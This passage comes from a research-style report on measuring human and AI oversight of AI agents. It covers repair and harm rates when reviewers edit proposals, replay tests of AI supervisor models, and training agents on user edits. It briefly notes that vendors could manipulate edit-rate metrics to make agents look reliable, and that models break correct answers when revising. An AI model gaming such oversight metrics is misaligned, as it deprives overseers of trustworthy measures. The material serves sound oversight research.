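Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the analysis to 33 students, who made 5,138 edits. While translating a 385-word text, each student repaired about 81 errors and added four or five, on average. About 45% of the edits were unnecessary. Deletions were the riskiest kind of edit, and 5.6% of them turned something right into something wrong, compared with 2.2% of all other edits.

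The translation systems were from 2016 or earlier, and current ones would leave far fewer errors to fix. Unnecessary edits might not decline as much, so reviewers today would probably add more errors relative to the number they fix.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares professional translators with experts in natural language processing, the field that develops translation software. Both groups corrected machine translations of specialised texts.

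| What happened | Language-processing experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed an error but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left an error alone | 68 | 131 |
| Changed correct text to something else correct | 99 | 49 |
| Made correct text wrong | 33 | 26 |

The experts repaired 72% of the errors and the translators 54%. The experts also spoiled correct text slightly more often, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Counting only new errors would therefore have made the better group look worse. The table leaves out correct text that nobody changed, so it doesn't give a harm rate.

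### Software fixes

A bug fix is an edit to code that is already in use. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes for bugs found after the release of four operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which involve parts of a program running at the same time, the figure was 39%.

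An incorrect fix may add a new bug or just fail to remove the old one, so these figures overstate the rate of edit-induced errors. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) counts new bugs separately in 100 fixes for neural-network code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of these fixes, 29 solved the original problem but caused a different one, and more than half of the new bugs caused crashes. The researchers identified new bugs from other users' replies, so they would have missed any that nobody mentioned.

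Other estimates are lower. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the operating-system study, quotes the software researcher Capers Jones, who estimated that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of all changes to the Firefox browser, including new features as well as fixes, introduced a bug.

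### Discharge orders written by pharmacists

*The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* (Onatade, Sawieres and colleagues, 2017) audited a London hospital where pharmacists routinely list the medicines that patients should take after they leave. The pharmacist writes the list without a doctor's draft, carrying over the medicines on the patient's hospital chart, restarting any that the hospital had paused and sometimes adding new ones. A doctor then checks and signs it.

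Trainee pharmacists compared 509 of these prescriptions with the chart, the patient's medication history and the final discharge document, and a senior pharmacist decided which discrepancies were errors. They found ten errors in 4,258 orders. Nine were omissions, such as leaving out an inhaler that a teenager with cystic fibrosis had used before and during the hospital stay. In the tenth, a patient already taking one antibiotic was given a second without good reason. A pharmacist who rated the errors thought one of the omissions, a child's emergency treatment for low blood sugar, could have caused temporary harm. A doctor thought none of the ten errors could have.

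### Where the new errors come from

Some errors arise when an editor changes one part of something and leaves a dependent part unchanged. In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the correctness of machine translation* (Koponen and Salmi, 2015), 48 students corrected Finnish sentences. Nearly half of the edited sentences contained language errors, some because a student had changed part of a sentence without adjusting the rest to match. Similarly, when two parts of a program use the same data at once, a developer may fix this by making one wait for the other, but a badly placed wait can leave both waiting forever. The 250-unit order with its outdated payment is another example. The agent that proposed its original email again after a reviewer's edit may be another, since the user's request still had the old wording.

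Reviewers also add errors when they replace correct content out of preference. This explains most of the incorrect edits by the five translation students, and 15 of their 36 new errors were needless deletions. Changing content that is already correct can't improve accuracy and may reduce it. Some people who introduced errors into correct agent plans may also have edited out of preference, but the experiment didn't record their reasons.

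An editor may also lack information that the proposer had. Epidemiologist Dolly Katz needed approval from 36 ethics boards for a tuberculosis study, according to Relias Media's *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes*. Some boards asked for wording that applies only to clinical trials, although the study only asked patients about their illness and treatment. Katz refused most of the boards' requests, so the case shows how such an error starts but isn't an example of one reaching patients.

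Yin and colleagues report that developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This fits the same explanation but doesn't prove it. If those developers also made 27% of the correct fixes, their inexperience made no difference.

A change can also break a rule the rest of the system relies on. In the diabetes project, some local forms required a local institution to approve every future use of the samples, a condition the central repository couldn't accept. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes how a fix for the security flaw CVE-2018-7191 added a check on device names. The check rejected most valid names, which created a new security flaw, and the developers had to issue another fix.

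When nobody checks the final version, existing errors can reach users, but the audits don't document how many do. The diabetes project's staff overlooked the faulty permissions until the repository reviewed the forms, so a late check clearly can cause trouble. The London hospital also has a gap, because no second pharmacist rechecks an order that a pharmacist amends at the doctor's request. But the audit examined the orders as they stood before the doctor's check, so it can't show whether these amendments caused errors.

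### Why the rates differ so much

The error rates vary partly because of what is counted. London's ten errors affected 0.2% of orders but 2% of prescriptions, because each prescription contained about eight orders. Only 2.9% of the 33 translation students' edits introduced an error, but the students averaged more than four new errors per text. The share of texts with at least one new error would probably have been close to 100%.

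| Work | What the audit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' discharge orders | Orders with an error | 0.2% |
| Students' translation edits | Edits that made correct text wrong | 2.9% |
| Cancer-trial consent forms | Forms with a serious anomaly | 10% |
| Firefox code | Changes that introduced a bug | 12.2% |
| Operating-system fixes | Fixes that were incorrect | 14.8% to 24.4% or more |
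| Stack Overflow fixes | Fixes that introduced a new bug | 29% |

The size and difficulty of the change probably matter as well. A pharmacist who reorders a medicine from the chart has little to work out, while a developer who fixes an operating system has to anticipate how the new code will interact with the rest of the system. The higher rates for concurrency bugs and badly structured programs also suggest this. No audit tested it by having the same people make both small and large changes.

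Expertise probably helped the London pharmacists, who wrote 75% to 80% of the hospital's discharge orders as part of their normal work. The Finnish translators were students, and people who answer questions on Stack Overflow may see only a fragment of the program they are fixing. But skilled editors don't necessarily add fewer errors. The language-processing experts added about as many as the translators did, though they were better at finding existing errors.

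Second checks don't explain London's low rate, because the audit counted errors before the doctor's check. Firefox's changes, in contrast, had already passed tests and code review. A second check can stop a particular error, as when Katz refused the clinical-trial wording. But the audits don't show how much difference second checks make overall, because none of them compares similar edits with and without one.

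### How the unedited versions would have fared

Apart from the translation studies, these audits can't show whether editing did more good than harm. If 20 of 100 fixes to an operating system are incorrect, the other 80 have still each removed a bug. Whether the fixes were worthwhile depends on how serious the new bugs were compared with the old ones. For consent forms, the cancer group treated its own template as the standard, so a local change that clarified a confusing passage wouldn't have counted as a repair.

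The London audit has no doctor-written versions of the same prescriptions to compare against. Onatade and colleagues cite another British study of an electronic system, which found errors in 8% of doctors' discharge orders. The gap is large, but the hospitals, patients and methods differed. Onatade and colleagues also cite an American pilot in which pharmacists and doctors checked each other's orders and rated 96% of the pharmacists' orders accurate, compared with 56% of the doctors'. The pilot counted any change to a dose or frequency as an inaccuracy, so some of the doctors' supposed errors may have been differences of opinion.

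A proper baseline includes work that was correct before editing, as tests on AI editors show. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) had language models try to fix 800 short programs, some correct and some faulty, over repeated rounds. Hidden tests showed whether each program worked before and after every change. The models' rate of breaking correct programs was at least as high as their rate of repairing faulty ones. People might do better, since they can leave a program alone when they see nothing wrong with it, but none of the software audits gave people working code to review.

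## How to measure oversight when reviewers edit

Whether a review helps depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often the reviewer fixes its errors (the repair rate), and how often the reviewer makes correct work wrong (the harm rate). Counts of approvals and edits don't measure any of these. With the same repair and harm rates, a reviewer can improve a weak agent's work and make a better agent's work worse.

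### One court, two approval rates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the US government may wiretap or search people for foreign intelligence. It has long had a reputation as a rubber stamp. According to The Washington Times (2018), it rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017.

The government must send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court can then raise concerns, and the government can revise the application before filing a final version, or drop it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives two sets of figures in its letter to Congress about 2025. The courts' administrators start from the proposed applications, while the department counts only the final ones.

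| Outcome in 2025 | Counting proposed applications | Counting final applications |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without modification | 157 (61.1%) | 242 (96.8%) |
| Modified | 82 (31.9%) | 8 (3.2%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5.8%) | None reported |
| Denied in full | 3 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Total | 257 | 250 |

The last column covers the 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance. The courts' count also includes four that the department filed for physical searches only, far too few to explain why one modification rate is ten times the other. The rates differ because the government makes many of the court's changes before it files the final version, which the court can then approve unchanged.

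Even the larger count leaves out some of the court's influence. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains that "modified" covers only substantive changes to the order the government wants the court to sign, such as a shorter duration or a different description of the target. It doesn't cover facts the government adds to its application in response to the court's questions. "Denied in part" means that the court approved some targets, places or methods but not others.

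How denials are counted probably also explains part of a jump in their number. The Washington Times reported 26 full denials in 2017, more than in the previous four decades. But the courts' own reports only go back to 2015, and their count of denials includes applications the government withdrew after learning that the court wouldn't grant them.

If a company logged only the version of an agent's action that finally ran, its approval rate would be close to 100% whether reviewers had rewritten a third of the actions or none of them.

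Starting the count earlier still doesn't show whether the review was good. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports that Judge Boasberg, who served on the court, answered the rubber-stamp charge by pointing out that about 20% of applications need changes before approval. The share for surveillance and search applications rose from 21% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, but the court may have become stricter or the government's drafts may have become worse. The figures also don't show how many of the 82 modifications in 2025 were improvements.

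### How often reviewers edit, and how much

The edit rate is the share of proposals that a reviewer changes. If reviewers stay equally careful, it gives some indication of the quality of the drafts. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. They made 664 deletions in 57 sessions with a basic system's drafts, but only 55 deletions in 55 sessions with a better system's. In both groups, more than 80% of the deletions removed something that a nearby description already covered, so the better system's drafts probably just contained less repetition.

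But the edit rate also falls when reviewers stop reading, and it can stay steady while they edit the wrong things. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge. Some of the AI's verdicts contained planted errors. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Someone looking only at the revision rate would see steady engagement and miss that the revisions had little to do with whether the AI was right. The experts did better when asked whether they agreed with the AI. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

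The edit rate is also easy to manipulate. A reviewer whose manager wants to see engagement can change a comma in every email. A vendor that wants its agent to look reliable can make editing awkward, or have the agent work out changes with the user in chat before it submits a formal request.

Edit distance measures how much text changed by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements, in characters or words, needed to turn one version into the other. The count is often divided by the length of the text. For a single number, the weight on advice is a similar measure. Edit distance is a reasonable guide to how much writing a draft saved, but a poor guide to how much an edit matters. Cutting the 400-unit order to 250 units replaces two characters, and the slip from `<` to `>` that would delete the wrong orders replaces one. A warmer greeting in an email could easily change 50 characters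 without affecting any decision.

The percentage of words changed understates important edits to long drafts. If a doctor corrects the dose in a 500-word note, only 0.2% of the words change, and that percentage would be even smaller if the agent padded its notes.

Edit distance also depends on who is editing. Hazra and colleagues found that people who believed they could recognise AI writing edited AI-written abstracts more heavily, although the link weakened once the analysis accounted for their confidence and how readable they found the text. The doctors in the Californian AI scribe pilot also differed widely in how much they edited.

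Heavy editing may not improve a text. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) recorded an average of 300 edit actions per abstract and found no improvement in final quality. Edits helped the weakest passages most and tended to make the best abstracts worse. This pattern may be partly statistical, since a text that scored unusually well partly by luck will tend to score lower after any change. But we would also expect it if people edited good and bad work alike.

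### Who decides what kind of edit it was

CHAP's optional flag separates edits that refine the AI's proposal from edits that substitute a different one. This distinction comes closer to what an overseer needs to know, but a high share of substitutions doesn't mean the reviewers are right.

The person who makes an edit usually also labels it, which weakens the split between refinements and substitutions. If substitutions need a second approval, a busy reviewer has a reason to call every edit a refinement. A team that wants to show that its agent makes good decisions also has a reason to do this.

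The surveillance court's administrators reduce this problem by publishing a list of changes that always count as substantive. A company could similarly count any change to a supplier, an amount, a recipient or a dose as a substitution, whatever the reviewer calls it. Software could apply this rule, but it would misclassify some edits, since correcting a typo in an email address changes the recipient but not the decision. A second person could label a random sample of edits to estimate how often this happens.

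### Counting repairs and new errors

Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals, 40 of them faulty. The reviewer repairs 22 of the faulty ones but breaks 6 of the 160 sound ones.

| Proposal | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Faulty | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The repair rate, *r*, is 22/40 = 55%. The harm rate, *h*, is 6/160 = 3.75%. Review cuts the number of faulty proposals from 40 (20%) to 24 (12%).

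You couldn't tell this from the totals alone. A fall from 40 to 24 would also fit a reviewer who repaired 16 proposals and broke none, or one who repaired all 40 and broke 24 others. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with a published test in which GPT-4 checked its own answers to 200 maths problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, repaired all nine and broken 17, or done anything in between. Only a record of each answer before and after the check would show which happened.

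Evaluators also have to apply the same test of correctness to the original proposal and the edited version. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that scoring software may fail to read a correct answer because of its format. If a revision then fixes only the format, the software will count it as a repair.

The table also allows a comparison with veto-only review. Suppose the same reviewer could only reject proposals, and rejected the 22 faulty ones they would have repaired and the six sound ones they would have broken.

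| Type of review | Right actions | Wrong actions | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 176 | 24 | 0 |
| Veto only | 154 | 18 | 28 |

Editing produces 22 more right actions and six more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong action does more than 22/6, or about 3.7, times as much harm as a right one does good. Editing is probably the better choice for drafts of routine emails, but probably not for commands on a live database. This example shows how to make the comparison, not how it usually comes out, because a real reviewer might not notice the same faults under both systems.

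### When the agent is too good for its reviewer

Let *q* be the share of proposals that are faulty before review. The reviewer repairs a share *qr* of all proposals and breaks a share (1 − *q*)*h*. Editing reduces errors only if

*qr* > (1 − *q*)*h*.

Adding *qh* to both sides gives *q*(*r* + *h*) > *h*, so

*q* > *h* / (*r* + *h*) = 0.0375 / (0.55 + 0.0375) ≈ 6.4%.

This reviewer adds more errors than they remove unless the agent gets more than 6.4% of its proposals wrong.

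| Faulty before review | Faulty after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 3% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 4.2% |

The error rate above which editing helps varies widely between kinds of work. The five Finnish translation students corrected most of the wrong words and introduced few errors, so their editing would help if more than about 3% of the words were wrong. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people made sound plans faulty about as often as they fixed the faulty currency plan, so editing would help only if nearly half of the plans were faulty.

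Tests of language models that revise their own answers show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted repairs and new errors for 29 models. Two of the results are useful to compare because their repair rates are almost identical.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before revision | 82.6% | 10.7% |
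| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even share of wrong answers | 35% | 13% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it started with so many more right answers that revision made its answers worse overall. A manager who compared only the last row would conclude that the small model was the better reviser.

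More rounds of the same review don't solve the problem. If both rates stay fixed, the share of faulty proposals settles at the break-even level, as *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) shows for teams of agents. In the 200-proposal example, the share would fall from 20% to 12.0% after one round, 8.7% after two and 7.3% after three, but never below 6.4%.

A company can instead send reviewers only the proposals most likely to be faulty, so that a larger share of what they edit is faulty. Zhang tested a version of this, using trained filters to choose which answers a model should revise. One model, Qwen2.5 7B, got 80.8% of the reading questions right at first, 72.3% after revising every answer, and 86.0% after revising only the answers a filter chose. With another model, the filter left accuracy on a test of causal reasoning at 56.1%, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.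 Zhang treats the filter results as exploratory.

The break-even formula counts every error equally. If an error that the reviewer adds does three times as much damage as one the agent makes, *h* must be multiplied by three, which raises the threshold in the example from 6.4% to 17%. To account for time, Lijo (2026) suggests in *Counting the Bandages* dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

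### Why the two rates don't stay fixed

A reviewer's repair rate with one agent may not carry over to a better one, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare (the prevalence effect). In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to miss the same cells.

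The students also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare. A reviewer of a better agent may therefore repair less and also break less, so the threshold could rise or fall. If the repair rate fell to 45% and the harm rate to 1.5%, the threshold would drop from 6.4% to 3.2%. If only the repair rate fell, to 30%, the threshold would rise to 11.1%.

A better agent's remaining errors may also be harder to see. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 volunteers to judge pairs of faces that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught fewer of the errors that remained at the software's stricter settings, because those pairs looked more alike. Overconfidence in the software doesn't explain the result, since the volunteers didn't know what it had decided and saw a mix of easy and hard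 pairs. They also did better with some companies' algorithms than with others of similar accuracy.

How carefully a reviewer checks can also depend on how reliable it believes the agent to be. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs with nine figures each. When the reviewer was told the true error rate of the AI that wrote the briefs, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer was a model given explicit penalties for checking and for errors, so the result doesn't show how far people would react in the same way.

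### How to estimate the rates

An auditor can take a random sample of proposals, including those the reviewer approved unchanged, and judge the AI's original and the reviewer's final version of each without knowing which is which. Leaving out the unchanged proposals would hide the faults the reviewer missed in them, and so overstate the share of faults the reviewer fixed.

Samples have to be larger than one might expect. With 22 repairs out of 40 and six new errors out of 160, the 95% ranges are roughly 40% to 69% for the repair rate and 1.7% to 7.9% for the harm rate. Combining the extremes puts the break-even point between 2% and 17%. This sample is therefore large enough to show that review helps an agent that is wrong 20% of the time, but too small to show whether it helps one that is wrong 5% of the time.

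When real faults are rare, a company can plant some, as *EduPanel* did. This makes the repair rate quicker to estimate, but seeing more faults may also keep reviewers more alert than usual. The measured rate could then be too high for ordinary work, though the extra alertness could also be a reason to keep planting faults permanently. Epping and colleagues found that people who practised on a balanced mix of images, with immediate feedback, missed fewer cancerous cells in a stream where such cells were rare.

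### Replaying a run with one action changed

A single order is either right or wrong after an edit, but an edit is harder to judge when an agent takes further steps. The agent may recover from its own mistake without help, or respond badly to a correct edit. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) accounts for this by rerunning the rest of the task with and without the edit.

The agent works in a simulated back office for an online shop, where it looks up policies, issues refunds, adjusts stock and sends emails. The software records every step. To test an edit, it restores the simulation to the moment before the chosen step, replaces the agent's action with the new one and lets the same agent carry on alone. It does this five times. It then restores the same moment five more times and lets the agent carry on from its original action, which serves as a placebo. The score, called causal repair,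 is

*ρ*(*t*, *a′*) = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(*t*, *a′*) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(*t*, *aₜ*).

Here *t* is the step, *a′* is the replacement, *aₜ* is the original action, and *k* is the number of continuations, here five. *Y* is 1 if a continuation ends with exactly the right refunds, stock changes and emails, and 0 otherwise. If four of five continuations succeed with the edit and one of five succeeds without it, the score is 80% − 20% = +60 points.

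When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. If they had not subtracted this placebo rate from the success rate of edited runs, an edit that changed nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

Comparing continuations with and without an edit also reveals harm when the original run failed. In one such run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Its refunds were all correct, but its email to the customer was missing something. Thirteen AI models each proposed one change. Nine rewrote the email, and their edits scored +60 or +80. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised one refund from €2.66 to €12.26. None of the five continuations with that change succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so the edit scored −60. Comparing only the outcomes before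 and after the edit would have missed this harm, because the original run had failed too.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the better models overall, averaging +47.1 points over 62 failed runs. The highest average was +51.3, and no two of the 13 models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Supervisors that step in during the run

In that test, the models were given the whole run and told that it had failed. Five models also worked as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor was given the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded, and the supervisor wasn't told which. The net score subtracts five points for each intervention.

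| Supervisor | Average gain on failing runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run (306 of 310 chances) but raised the success rate by less than half, so counting only their interventions would have made them look close to perfect.

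At least for GPT-6.1 Sol, skill at explaining failures afterwards was also a poor predictor of skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 on the same 62 runs when it could see how they ended, but as a live supervisor it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make its mistake.

False alarms did no measurable harm. The supervisor usually issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's, and the agent still completed the task. But the five-point penalty matters more when most runs are sound. On these figures, the penalty would outweigh the benefit of GPT-6 Luna's interventions if fewer than about 3% of runs were heading for failure, compared with 71% in the test.

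### What the replays leave out

All the supervisors in *ReplayRCA* are models, so the results don't show how well people would supervise. The shop is a simulation, 41 of the 62 failures come from a single agent, and each run allows only one edit. The software also strips out any explanation, so the supervisor can't tell the agent the reason for an edit, as a human reviewer usually could.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably. In 210 attempts with a stronger agent, they found three repeated failures, none stable enough to use. The method is therefore hardest to use with agents that fail rarely and unpredictably, the same agents a reviewer is most likely to harm.

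A replay is also reliable only if it fully restores the original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the simulation's place in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. *ReplayRCA* avoids this problem by using a simulation with no randomness and checking that every recorded step gives an identical result. A company's real systems, where prices change and customers reply, would be much harder to restore.

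Several other methods replay runs to find the cause of a failure or a way to fix it. CausalFlow replaces a step and runs the steps after it, DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point, and REFLECT inserts a message with a correction. Canale and Soulis write that none of the earlier methods scores its repairs against a paired placebo, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe placebo controls in REFLECT. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no method that reported how closely its replays matched the original runs.

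Checking only whether the task ended well can also miss risks that arise along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases in which a medical AI had made a mistake, and compared two responses to the first error. Telling the AI only to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6%. But a new, unrelated risk to the patient appeared within the next two decisions after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. Few of the corrections were risky in themselves. The AI seems to have kept applying them after new test results made them out of date.

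These were comments that the AI acted on, not direct edits, but an edited treatment plan could go out of date in the same way. A repair rate measured only up to the edited step would not capture this.

Such measurements also depend on who decides what counts as a fault. When ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was only slightly better than chance. An AI judge rated 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard. Two auditors of the same reviewer could therefore disagree widely about what share of the AI's proposals was faulty, even before they examined any edits.

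## Using reviewers' edits to train agents

Developers can use a reviewer's edits to improve the agent's later proposals. In tests with simulated reviewers, learning from edits reduced the editing needed by 73% to 78% in the best cases. Those reviewers checked every draft and edited it toward fixed preferences, which real reviewers don't reliably do.

### What one edit can teach

When a reviewer cuts an agent's long, formal email to three friendly sentences, developers can train the agent's model to imitate the edited email, or to prefer it to the draft. They can also measure how much the reviewer changed and train the model to keep that amount low. Without changing the model, they can store a note, such as "The reviewer prefers short, friendly emails", for the agent to read next time.

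These methods also differ in what they learn when the reviewer changes nothing.

| Use of the edit | Lesson from an edited draft | Lesson from an unedited draft |
|---|---|---|
| Example to imitate | Write the edited version | Write the same thing again |
| Preference pair | Favour the edited version over the draft | None |
| Cost | Drafts like this need a lot of editing | Drafts like this are perfect |
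| Stored note | A new note that explains the edit | The notes behind this draft were right |

### Notes about what the reviewer wants

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a framework called PRELUDE for inferring people's preferences from their edits, and a method called CIPHER that does so with stored notes. CIPHER works as follows:

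1. The agent receives a task, such as an article to summarise, and the software finds the most similar past tasks (five, in one version).
2. A language model merges the notes stored with those tasks into one description of what the user wants.
3. The agent writes a draft with that description in its instructions.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. After a substantial edit, the model writes a new note to explain it. Otherwise, the software stores the description from step 2 again, as if the user had confirmed it.

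GPT-4 simulated a user who wanted different styles for different kinds of text, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and emojis for research abstracts. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An agent given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Two simpler methods that wrote a single note to cover every kind of text increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35%, so applying a preference to the wrong kind of text can be worse than learning nothing.

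A later method, PROSE, described in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), tests each note before storing it. The model writes the text again using the note, compares the result with the user's version and revises the note, up to five times. It then removes any part of the note that the user's other texts don't support. On a scale from 0 (no notes) to 100 (the true preferences), PROSE scored 73 and CIPHER 40. Showing the model the user's past texts scored 84, and adding PROSE's notes to those texts raised the score to 88.

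PROSE learned from texts the user wrote from scratch, not from edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose this partly because a draft influences what the user writes, so the edited version still contains some of the agent's preferences. They also point out that when a user leaves a draft unedited, it may match all of the user's preferences or only most of them.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies stored notes to an agent that organises seminars. In the paper's example, a speaker asks to present over Zoom, the organiser agrees, and the software adds a rule that allows Zoom when speakers request it. The software then doesn't have to ask the organiser next time, but the organiser may have meant to make an exception for one person. Ten people who used the system for two days became more comfortable handing over tasks, but this doesn't show that the stored rules were right.

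Written notes may suit matters of style better than choices between actions. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), an agent had to pick the skill a particular user would want. It was right 23.7% of the time without notes, and 23.5% and 23.1% of the time with two kinds of written summary of the user's history, but 37.2% of the time with another kind of profile.

Judging when a note should affect the answer is also hard to automate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the answer that used stored memories in 45.0% of 291 comparisons, while a standard scoring model scored it higher in 81.1%.

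### Changing the model itself

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare imitation with preference pairs. Let *x* be the task, *y* the agent's draft and *y′* the edited version. Imitation adjusts the model to maximise the average of

log π(*y′* | *x*),

where π(*y′* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes the edited version when given the task.

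For preference pairs, they use a method called direct preference optimisation, which maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π(*y′* | *x*) / π₀(*y′* | *x*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] ).

Here π₀ is the model before training, β is a scaling factor, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose π₀ gives the edited version a probability of 1% and the draft 4% (the probabilities of real texts would be tiny). Before training, σ's output is 50%. If training moves both probabilities to 2%, the edited version becomes twice as likely and the draft half as likely, so with β = 1, the output rises to 80%. But it also rises to 80% if the edited version stays at 1% and the draft falls to 1%. Training can therefore raise the output just by making the draft less likely, without making the model any better at writing what the reviewer wanted.

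Misra and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, with another language model playing the user. In some of the training data, the user made only some of the changes they wanted, but in the test they always made all of them. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
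|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both formulas together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training models to imitate the edited versions did little to improve summaries when the edits were partial, because those versions still fell short of what the user wanted. Training on preference pairs alone made one set of summaries worse than no training did. Models trained this way often repeated text until they hit the length limit, and Misra and colleagues cut off the repeats before scoring.

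The last method keeps several trained models and gradually favours whichever has needed the least editing. It wasn't the best in any column, but it improved on the untrained model in all four. Misra and colleagues didn't test training on the amount of editing, which they found hard to implement.

### Corrections compared with verdicts

An edit can carry more information than a yes or no, and one experiment suggests that agents can use that information. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents attempt 97 customer service tasks for a simulated bank, four times each. After every attempt, one version of the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, while another also received the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. Both stored their lessons as rules of the form "when this happens, do that".

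Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. But lessons from corrections were less stable. Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections and 88% with verdicts alone.

The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Their corrections came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always right, and the agents saw the same tasks again. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the corrections contain mistakes or the tasks are new.

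### Interventions as clues to the cause of a failure

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used corrections to look inside the model for the cause of a mistake. They studied agents that ask unnecessary questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when the user could mean only one draft. In their very small test environment, the agent saw a one-line request and three items, and had to act on an item or ask a question. Each request came in two versions with identical wording but different items, so the request was clear in one and ambiguous in the other.

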